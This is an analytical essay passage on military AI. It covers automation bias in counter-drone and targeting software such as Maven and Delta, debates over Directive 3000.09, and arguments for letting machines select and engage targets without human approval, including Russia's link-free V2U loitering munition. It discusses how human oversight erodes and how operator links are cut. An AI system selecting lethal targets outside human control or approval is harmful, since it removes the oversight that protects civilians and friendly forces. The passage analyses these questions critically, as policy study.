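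Finally, the screen leaves out some options. It might list a jammer, a gun and an interceptor, but not calling the nearest airport, ordering people to take shelter or watching for another ten seconds. An operator who sees only weapons listed is less likely to consider these alternatives, even when waiting is the better choice.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a pair of articles from the US National Defense University, argue that when software ranks, frames and narrows the options, it partly determines a decision before a person takes part. They describe a gradual shift. At first the software gathers data and a person decides. As the software does more of the sorting, the person becomes a supervisor. With still more autonomy, people influence events mainly by designing the system and authorising its use. Meanwhile, users learn to question a system less when it performs quickly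 and consistently.

They also warn of a feedback loop, because commanders often learn the results of an attack through the same data systems that informed it. If the software labels a party balloon a drone and the crew fires, the software may record a destroyed drone when the track vanishes. Engineers who use that record to evaluate or retrain the software would then be counting its mistake as a success.

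These mechanisms are plausible, but the articles do not measure how often the mechanisms mislead crews. Annett and Giordano write that early intelligence systems have already narrowed people's choices in this way, but they do not name any of those systems. They also state that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all engagements with AI-based systems, but the directive's text contains no such requirement. Studies such as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provide more direct evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

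In their second article, Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy (assistive, advisory, supervisory, conditional and high) and the human role at each. The list screen is assistive and the recommendation screen is advisory. The countdown screen is harder to place because its operator oversees the system and can intervene, as at the supervisory level, but the system selects targets and fires by itself, as at the conditional level. When twenty drones arrive, the operator can do little to affect most of the engagements, and human authority lies mainly with whoever designed and authorised the system. A scheme with one human role per level cannot show how workload changes that role.

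The articles define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" the system's outputs. People may exercise it when the decision is made "or through upstream design authority". Read literally, the definition would let an engineer satisfy it by choosing the ten-second countdown. Annett and Giordano clearly want more, since they call passive monitoring insufficient and ask for deliberate reviews that the system enforces.

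Their proposed model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), adjusts the level of autonomy to the mission and its risks. It includes checkpoints where a person must take part, understandable outputs, and auditable decision logs. At the counter-drone station, a commander might allow the countdown for fast, low tracks coming from enemy territory and require a click for anything near a friendly flight path. This would reserve the operator's time for the tracks where a mistake is most likely. But if fifteen of the twenty drones flew near that path, the operator would have 2 seconds for each, and the checkpoints would become another formality. The articles do not explain how to set the thresholds to avoid this. The logs would help reveal the problem if they recorded not only the click but also what was on the screen and for how long.

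*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues instead that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of an autonomous weapon, and that the debate should be about human command rather than human control. This correctly makes the commander who chose the countdown screen responsible for what it does. But a commander can be responsible for a shot without having decided to take it, for example if the software alone chose to destroy a friendly drone that the commander did not know was there.

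No single commander makes all the earlier choices either. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency in targeting as distributed across many places and networked systems. At the counter-drone station, one company may have set the radar filter, another the ranking, and a headquarters the length of the countdown.

### Whether the software is itself a weapon

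Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS go further and conclude from this spread of decisions that the directive should count the software that directs strikes as an autonomous weapon system. They start from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system can do, not what it is made of. People tend to apply it to the drone or missile that does the damage, even though in a networked force software increasingly combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and determines when and with what to strike. Bondar and Mande's definition would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

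Bondar and Mande's main evidence is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps units tell friend from foe and coordinate their drones. Bondar and Mande report that a strike with a single piloted drone typically takes three to six people, and they see software as the only way to manage such a force at scale.

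This shows how much a modern force depends on its software, but not that the software already decides what to attack. Bondar and Mande write that it will "soon" choose targets without an operator in the loop, and they do not describe Delta ordering strikes on its own. As long as an operator must approve each target, the software does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The argument is stronger for a more automated counter-drone network, such as one with ten radars, one command program and forty interceptors that each home in on whatever track they receive. An inspector who examined a single interceptor might call it semi-autonomous because it attacks only its assigned target. But if the program assigns tracks without operator input, the program selects the targets. The CSIS definition would clearly bring the program under the directive's testing and review rules.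 A substantial change to its algorithms could then require a new review even if the interceptors stayed the same.

At a staffed base, the new definition might still not lead to a senior review, because the directive exempts supervised local defences against objects such as drones. The definition would matter more if the same program began directing interceptors along a front line.

Bondar and Mande go further and say the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include the list screen, and perhaps even the filter that removes birds, since both affect what the crew shoots at. Reviewing all such software as a weapon would slow the rapid experiments with autonomy that they want. Their narrower definition avoids this but leaves out the recommendation screen, even when the operator is clicking without checking.

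Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, would update the existing definitions rather than overhaul them. Like the Altius, the Turkish Kargu-2 drone illustrates his point that a weapon's category depends partly on how people use it. Its manufacturer says its precision strikes are carried out entirely by a human operator. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, a label the manufacturer disputes.

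Tan's approach would keep the current categories but specify which one applies to the counter-drone network in each setting. The network would be semi-autonomous while an operator selects the tracks and operator-supervised while the countdown runs. Tan also wants the department to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. That would help settle whether an operator can approve strikes on twenty drones with one click if they arrive from different directions.

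He also wants the directive to address AI agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". In a counter-drone network, such an agent might detect a raid forming, redirect the radars, move interceptors between bases and propose a change from "weapons tight" to "weapons free". It could therefore change what others were allowed to fire at without ever firing itself. Tan finds it unclear where such agents fall under the directive. He accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a mesh of connected platforms than in any single weapon, which is much of what Bondar and Mande argue. He differs from them mainly in wanting to clarify the existing categories before extending them.

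Wood and colleagues would debate each kind of military AI separately, because a criticism of one may not apply to another. Software that recommends targets lets people offload a serious moral and legal decision, whereas software that guides a weapon's final approach to a target within limits that people have set mainly raises questions of reliability. For example, they ask whether 800,000 training images are enough for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, since that many images would make less than ten hours of video. The comparison is loose, because varied images could teach the software more than the same number of consecutive video frames. But debates about AI in general tend to miss specific questions like this one.

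Under this approach, each part of the counter-drone network would have its own test. Engineers would measure how often the identification software confuses friendly drones with hostile ones. Observers would check whether crews approve recommendations without reading them. Test pilots would fly two drones close together to see whether an interceptor hits the right one. If the interceptors coordinated as a swarm, testers would also need to check what each one does after losing contact with the others.

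Testing the parts separately can miss how they perform together. If a track passes through four programs that each handle 98% of tracks correctly, their mistakes are independent, and no later step corrects them, the network handles only about 92% correctly. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often combine several kinds of AI, but they largely set aside the effects of context for reasons of length. They also point out that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake, which is worse in the targeting tool only because of how people use its output. The operator can check a false "hostile" label on the list screen, but on the countdown screen the same label starts the countdown.

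The department could adopt parts of all three proposals by testing each program separately, reviewing the whole network as a weapon, and stating which category applies in each mode. But the operator at the recommendation screen would still have no more than 1.5 seconds per drone. To allow more time, the commander would need more operators, earlier detection, or a limit on how many recommendations one person receives at once.

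## The case for AI as an aid to human commanders

Software can give people more time to decide by taking over the work around a decision. Supporters call AI used this way a force multiplier, a military term for anything that lets the same number of people achieve more. Their argument has four premises:

- Military staffs receive more information than they can use.
- AI can process it with fewer people and in less time, at least as accurately.
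- People spend the time they save on judgment.
- The commander stays responsible for the decision.

If all four are true, AI improves command without taking over any of it.

Senior American officers make nearly the same argument. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that the United States does not use AI to replace people, whereas China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to. Outside the armed forces, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* concludes that the main American targeting software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

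Some people accept only part of the case for AI as an aid. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, use the US Army's distinction between the art of command, which includes judgment and leadership, and the science of control, the procedures and information systems that support it. They want AI to serve the commander and fear that perfecting the science of control will weaken the art of command. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, treats the aid as a first stage. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Hiatt wants to work towards systems that people start and then leave to run.

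### How the Maven Smart System works

The software CSIS describes is the Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. Probasco (2024) recounts in *Building the Tech Coalition* how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and how engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles.

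Suppose a headquarters is looking for mobile missile launchers. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

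The staff then decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is, with friendly forces and civilians shown on the same map. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the launcher by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one and sends a strike request up the chain of command. Once someone with authority approves it, the user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. Maven also stores the damage assessment.

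Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Some of the time saved therefore comes from connecting databases, which doesn't require AI.

Maven has also included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question these models in ordinary language and use them to search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A former technology chief of the Maven programme said they could also help interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. These tasks are closer to a commander's own work than marking launchers is.

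The evidence that staffs have too much information is strong. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of its images. That figure overstates how much imagery a commander needs examined, since many of the images show empty sea or farmland. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staffs had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His figures are from memory, and he has an interest in the project's reputation, but they describe the problem Maven was meant to solve.

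### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that AI reduces the number of staff needed for targeting comes from Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

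Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. In Scarlet Dragon, troops began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco does not define "performance" or publish the times, error rates or numbers of targets behind the comparison. She studied how the armed forces developed Maven, and considered its operational details unsuitable for publication.

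Probasco's figure for 2003 probably counts far more than the targeting cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical record of the air war, lists 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre on 21 March, up from 672 before the war. That is close to her figure, for which she gives no source. The centre ran an air campaign of 41,404 flights, including refuelling and transport. Over 30 days, its urgent-target process produced 156 missions against leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other mobile or important targets, or about 28 missions a day in total.

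The 2003 cell did depend on the wider centre. It worked with other planners there before any attack went ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. But a comparison that counts everyone who supported that cell should also count everyone who supported the cell of 20, and nobody has published that total. At least 21 companies helped to build the corps's system, some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, and a national intelligence agency produced computer-vision models.

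The work in the exercise may also have differed from the work in 2003. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the team estimated the danger to civilians before each strike that year and looked for ways to reduce it. An exercise can rehearse that step, but without civilians living near the target or an enemy who jams satellites or moves a launcher into a school playground. The comparison is good evidence that a small cell with Maven can run a fast targeting process in an exercise, but it does not establish that AI can replace 99% of a wartime staff.

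Later accounts have overstated the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Probasco for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but her comparison was of staff numbers (2,000 versus 20), not time.

The evidence for AI's accuracy is weaker. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The software has since improved, but the armed forces have not published a newer comparison with human analysts.

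A program that is less accurate than human analysts can still help if it examines more images. Suppose a day's images contain 1,000 launchers, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images, containing 100 launchers. If they recognise 84% of those, they find 84. A program that recognises 60% but scans every image finds 600. It will also mistake some lorries and farm machinery for launchers, so analysts have to check its results, and the arrangement works only while they have time to do so. Central Command described this division of labour in Iran, where AI did the first screening and analysts verified the results.

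When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off after seeing their accuracy fall. This is encouraging evidence that trained users can supervise such tools, at least in exercises where the engineers are in the same room.

### Maven in the war with Iran

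The United States began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Manson's *War Games* (2026). By 11 March the total was above 5,500. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which Stanley credited partly to Maven.

These figures are counts of targets struck, not of decisions made with AI. Planners can prepare an opening attack long in advance, so staff may not have found and approved all 1,000 targets on the first day. The average over the 38 days was 342 a day, about a third of the first day's total. The number of attacks also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and Stanley himself questioned whether American supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years.

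CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper was more modest, describing the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The U.S. Air Force figures also make the tenfold claim hard to accept. They record strikes on 19,898 aim points in Iraq over 30 days, or about 660 a day, long before Maven existed. One target can contain several aim points, and most of these strikes were against forces in the field, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from Iran. But they show that a large air force could attack hundreds of points a day without this software. Maven may have changed how many people the work required and how quickly they could respond to something new, but neither figure is public.

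The totals also don't show how many targets were correctly identified. Central Command was investigating reports of civilian harm, including a strike on a girls' school, but there was no indication at the time whether AI had played a part. The Carnegie Endowment's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) notes that key details of the AI's use in Iran remain hidden from the public.

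The Pentagon expanded Maven without waiting for a public assessment. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, and wrote that this would provide "stable funding" (DefenseScoop, 2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The next year's budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. This growth shows that commands want the software, though some of the growth came from the Pentagon's decision to distribute Maven more widely.

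### How Ukraine's Delta grew

Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software that began as a volunteers' map, helps people close to the fighting. Its developers added functions as units needed them, including secure messaging and live drone video with AI analysis. Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that Delta is useful because its developers gave front-line units what they asked for, instead of building a tool for a senior commander to manage the whole force in detail.

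The developers also connected modern sources such as drones and commercial satellites first, and later added links to NATO systems and Polish artillery software. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, so a unit without a shared map could easily jam, collide with or shoot down a neighbouring unit's aircraft. A map showing whose drone is where helps a crew judge an unidentified track. American soldiers at Fort Hancock lacked that information when they shot down a border agency's drone.

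Bondar and Mande contrast this with American programmes, which they say start from grand concepts at the top. They add that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and does not yet coordinate thousands of drones in real time, and that each armed service is building its own system alongside it. The contrast is fair for the wider American effort but less so for Maven, which the 18th Airborne Corps developed by using it and telling engineers what did not work.

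Russian military writers have called Delta a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Russia's decision to copy Delta is better evidence of its value than praise from its makers, but it does not show how much time Delta saves or how many mistakes it prevents. The software's effect would be hard to separate from that of Ukraine's other advantages, including experienced crews and cheap drones.

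### Aids for counter-drone crews

Counter-drone crews have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the radar, camera and radio receiver each have their own screen, the operator has to work out whether three detections are one drone or three. Software that merges detections of the same object into a single track removes that work and gives the operator more evidence for identifying the object.

Merged data can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a radar reports 200 objects in a night, of which 2 are drones and the rest are birds, cars and trees. If a camera program correctly rejects 95% of the harmless objects, the crew has about 10 false alarms to examine instead of 198. If the program also wrongly rejects 5% of the drones, the crew will miss one about every ten nights. Engineers can make the program less strict to catch more drones, but then the crew has more false alarms to examine. A maker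 who advertises fewer false alarms should also state how many drones the program misses.

AI can also reduce the time an operator spends choosing an effector. In the earlier example of an operator with a 3 km radar, a recommended weapon saved 4 seconds per drone and raised the number of drones the operator could judge from three to five. These figures are calculated from assumed times, and a field test could give different results. At the conference Barrett covered, Hiatt said that crews worry less about the cost of each shot than about running out of ammunition. A useful system would therefore recommend a jammer or a microwave weapon against a cheap quadcopter and save the interceptors. Hiatt's company sells weapons of that kind, so he has a commercial interest in expressing confidence in them.

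The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* makes a broader case for such software, arguing that units down to the platoon need some defence against drones and that the Army should use AI to get more from its existing sensors and weapons before waiting for new ones. This could be quicker than buying new weapons, but software cannot extend a machine gun's range. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training that troops need to trust it.

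Other software looks for patterns in drone sightings after the drones have gone. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) describes a product by the company Base Operations that compares sightings at different Air Force bases. It would replace a slow process in which staff plotted detections from a spreadsheet, sent them to another agency for two months of analysis and got back a slide presentation that was already out of date. Some officers also turned each day's sightings into a slide for their commander.

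The software looks for flights that resemble each other and recommends whether a sighting needs a closer look. The Air Force's transport command wants to know whether each drone operator is "careless, clueless, or criminal". In December 2026 the Air Force expanded the contract by up to $2 million, to last until early 2028. The company's chief executive says users want the prototype immediately, but she is selling it and gives no figures for how often its recommendations are right.

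This kind of aid may suit commanders better than one that works during an attack, because nobody has to respond within seconds. If it finds that drones appear over three bases shortly before certain aircraft leave, commanders can change the departure times or move a radar. They also have time to check the pattern, which they need to do because bases with more sensors report more drones. The head of US Northern Command could not say whether incursions were increasing or whether more systems were detecting them, and software trained on the same reports cannot determine this either.

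### More targets or more thought

The hardest premise to support is that people use the time they save for judgment, because they may use it to process more targets. GZERO Media (2026) relays an account by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven. She said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, while people's ability to verify or cross-check the results was "quietly eroding". A commander who personally reviewed every target around the clock would have 86 seconds for each at 1,000 a day and 17 seconds at 5,000. Many people share the work in practice, but unless their number also grows fivefold, they have less time for each target.

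Cukor's percentages can illustrate the choice. Suppose one target takes 100 minutes of staff time, 97 to collect the data and 3 to analyse it, and Maven cuts the collection to 7 minutes. The staff can now divide the same working hours in several ways:

| Number of targets | Staff time per target | Time left for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Twice as many | 50 minutes | 43 minutes |
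| Ten times as many | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Twelve times as many | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 1 minute 20 seconds |

The staff can handle twice as many targets and still think about each one fourteen times as long as before. The time for analysing each target falls below its old level only when they handle more than ten times as many. Defenders of the force multiplier can therefore argue that the software does not force anyone to hurry. On this view, the commander chooses how to use the time, and a commander who uses it badly is still in command but has made a poor decision.

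The reply is correct about who has the authority, but the pace of decisions and the way officials measure success also influence the choice. Army leaders hope to use Maven to help firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Officials cite the number of targets struck when they praise the system. A commander who took twice as long over each target and struck half as many would have little to show for the extra care, because that number does not include mistakes avoided.

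The strike rate in Iran is consistent with either account. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day and American forces struck an average of 342, they had considerable spare capacity. They could have checked targets more carefully, built up a longer list to attack later, or reassigned the analysts. Processing a target involves more than striking it, so the gap does not show which of these happened.

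The objection is weaker for a crew defending against drones, because the attacker decides how many arrive. If a weapon recommendation saves the operator enough time to judge two more drones, the crew can respond to two that would otherwise have reached the base unopposed. A commander choosing targets in another country usually has more freedom to postpone some strikes, although a missile launcher that is about to fire may require an immediate decision.

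Saving time also does not guarantee good judgment. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system running GPT-4o for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. One still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay". In another exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan until the person running the exercise pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. They still sensibly advise staff to think through a problem before asking the software about it, and to learn in training where the software fails.

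It is easier to establish that a commander is responsible for a decision than that the commander used judgment in making it. INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, holds that faster decisions do not reduce commanders' accountability, a position consistent with Directive 3000.09 and the law of war. But a commander can be fully responsible for 5,000 targets after examining only a few of them.

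Maven's records could show how people spend the time, if they include when an analyst opened a target's file, what evidence was on the screen and when somebody approved the strike. The most useful figures would be the minutes of human attention per target before and after the language models were added, the share of the software's mistakes that people caught, and the rate of wrongly identified targets for comparable kinds of strike. The force-multiplier argument would be stronger if attention per target rose or held steady and errors fell. If the number of targets rose while attention fell and errors increased, Manson's concern would be justified.

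An exercise could isolate the software's effect. Two similar staffs, one with Maven and one without, would work through the same scenario for the same number of hours, and the organisers would hide civilian vehicles and friendly units among the targets. In some rounds the commander would demand as many strikes as possible, and in others a fixed number. If the staff with Maven made fewer mistakes than the other staff when the number was fixed but more when it was not, the fault would lie mainly with the commander's demand for more strikes. The Pentagon already has a reason to run such a test, because Feinberg's memo is meant to bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for Maven's performance, according to Bloomberg (2026).

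## The case for giving machines parts of command

Maven and Delta help people choose targets, but people still decide whether to attack. Supporters of delegation want software to make some of those decisions under conditions that a commander has set. They argue that an enemy who no longer waits for human approval will act first, and that jamming will cut many weapons off from the people who are meant to approve their attacks. They also argue that commanders already hand decisions to subordinates they cannot watch, and that machines are, or soon will be, reliable enough to deserve similar trust. If all this is right, an army that keeps a person in every decision will lose to an army that lets machines make some decisions alone.

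Much of this case comes from Bondar and Mande of CSIS, who write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia gains experience with autonomous weapons while the United States deliberates. The speakers at the counter-drone panel that Barrett covered also warned of fast, reckless enemy AI agents that work under less oversight than American ones.

### An enemy who delegates will act faster

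Human approval often delays the defense against a jet drone at close range, but it adds little to the length of an attack drone's mission. If the drone takes 30 minutes to reach and search an area, and an operator takes one minute to approve a target, removing the approval shortens the mission by about 3%. The larger saving is in people, because a team that only had to launch its drones could send many more than one that needs three to six people for each piloted strike.

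Russia's V2U is the best-documented weapon that may already choose its own targets. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it, with a 2.9 kg warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who inspects recovered drones. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. An operator could also fly it by hand over the mobile network, through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card.

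Later versions seem to lack that link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Without a link, nobody can choose the target in flight or call off the attack. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. A drone without a link could also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so the missing modem alone does not prove that software picks the targets. But the V2U carries a computer powerful enough for image recognition, which is more than it would need to fly to preset coordinates.

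The most alarming report is of an attack in May 2025 on the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov said that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived, using colours painted on their wings to recognise each other. CSIS treats this as a group of machines choosing a target together. Yet the V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to direct the attack. If the drones did choose the target without an operator, Long War Journal suggests that their software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or that developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers often use them.

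Analysts disagree about how autonomous Russia's drones have become. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator to identify a target or adapt the software to a new environment. The V2U is good evidence that Russia will keep developing such a weapon despite civilian casualties. But none of these accounts gives its hit rate or compares it with piloted drones, so it is weak evidence that delegating to machines has given Russia an advantage.

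China's armed forces publicly reject the idea that AI should replace commanders, although the retired American general Ross Coffman has said that China aims to replace people. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from People's Liberation Army Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision or the responsibility for it rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim counted keywords and did not judge each article by hand. He notes that the newspaper shows what the leadership has authorised but cannot show what officers privately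 believe.

The Chinese military's purchasing requests show strong interest in AI that supports commanders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Many others were for decision-support systems, which Chinese leaders see as a way to make up for weak officers. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished weapons.

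The shortage of experienced officers has since become worse. In January 2026 China put two of its most senior generals under investigation, and five of the six men Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim argues that Xi may hope machines will make up for the shortage, but that the purges could spoil the data those machines need. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and planning software would treat the exaggeration as fact. Software that relies on radar or cameras is less exposed to this problem. Lim found no article that linked the purges to bad data for AI, though an official newspaper would be unlikely to print one. His argument is plausible, but he does not identify a system that has failed this way.

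Chinese specialists also worry about losing control. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Almost all of those that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control, because operations would move faster and machines might make some of the decisions. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a separate review of 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found fears that untrustworthy systems would kill civilians, attack friendly forces or start a war.

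Rong and Hu (2025) pose the dilemma most directly in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, where they ask whether commanders could give firing authority to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the Chinese military's first large computer war-gaming system. They write that the weapons will deter an enemy much less if commanders withhold this authority, but that granting it will give machines power over life and death. They also fear that AI will favour the attacker, so that each side's best defence is to strike first.

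This fear points to a gap in the argument from speed. An enemy's fast drones are a good reason to automate the defence against them, but shooting down a V2U quickly does not require building an American version of it. Letting software choose targets in enemy territory needs a separate justification, because it would give the enemy the same reason to hurry.

### Jamming cuts the link to the operator

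Bondar and Mande call the link to the operator, or "tether", the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Jamming, hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can all cut it. A drone that has lost contact can abort its mission, continue against a target its operator has already selected, or look for a new target by itself.

If a drone can keep attacking a target its operator has already selected after losing contact, a human still makes the decision and much of the jamming is defeated. For example, the operator chooses a parked missile launcher while the link works, and the drone's software guides it over the last few kilometres. This fails if the launcher drives away, or if nobody had found it before the drone lost contact. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest when a commander wants to find new targets inside heavily jammed territory.

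Jamming rarely cuts off the operators defending a base from their weapons. The operator may sit a few hundred metres from the gun and control it by cable, which a jammer cannot affect. Interceptors need a radio link after launch, but their operator has usually chosen the target by then. Time is shortest in close-range defence, while jamming matters most in attacks far from the operator, who often has more time to decide. The two reasons for delegation therefore mostly apply to different weapons, and combining them makes the case look stronger than it is for any one weapon.

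Cutting the link on purpose, as Russia seems to have done with the V2U, also has drawbacks. Nobody can call the drone off if a bus drives up beside the target. The drone also can't report what it hit, so engineers have to guess unless a second drone is watching. A weapon that never reports back is a poor source of lessons, although Bondar and Mande write that Russia is learning from every engagement. Beskrestnov said in May 2025 that Russia was training the V2U's software through use, but the drones still seem to have had modems then.

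### Commanders already delegate to subordinates

One argument for giving machines parts of command treats a machine as another subordinate. Headquarters lose contact with soldiers as well as with drones, and Western armies prepare for this with mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A captain who has been out of contact for six hours may make decisions that get people killed, and the commander is still responsible for having sent that captain.

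China's armed forces are less comfortable delegating decisions to human officers. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers favour mission command, but that it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. A government that distrusts its officers might prefer software because it expects software to do exactly as instructed, whereas mission command trusts officers to use their own judgement.

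A commander can reasonably trust a captain partly because the captain understands the intent behind an order. Suppose the commander of a base wants the runway kept open for wounded soldiers and orders the crew to fire at any slow, unscheduled aircraft after midnight. If one approaches at 3 a.m., a captain who knows the purpose of the order will suspect an evacuation helicopter and radio it, whereas a gun that follows the rule will fire. Language models can now read orders and explanations, so some machines may be able to take account of intent. But the commander has seen the captain handle surprises in training, and would need comparable evidence about the model.

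Human soldiers can also refuse orders. They have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful ones, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the AI provisions in the Senate defence bill, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Conscience is an imperfect safeguard, since soldiers have often obeyed criminal orders. Machines can have a more limited safeguard built in. The laser on the Mexican border, for example, is designed not to fire when its beam might endanger an aircraft, but someone can change its settings. A commander who wants to shell a village needs gunners willing to do it, but with automatic guns may need only one technician. Built-in limits protect against this only if the commander cannot remove them alone.

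Courts can also punish the captain. The prospect of prison deters some crimes, and a trial gives victims a public judgment. The threat of punishment does not deter software, but engineers can correct it, and correcting every copy may prevent a repeat better than jailing one soldier. However, correction does nothing for the victims, and it does not deter careless releases unless the people responsible face consequences.

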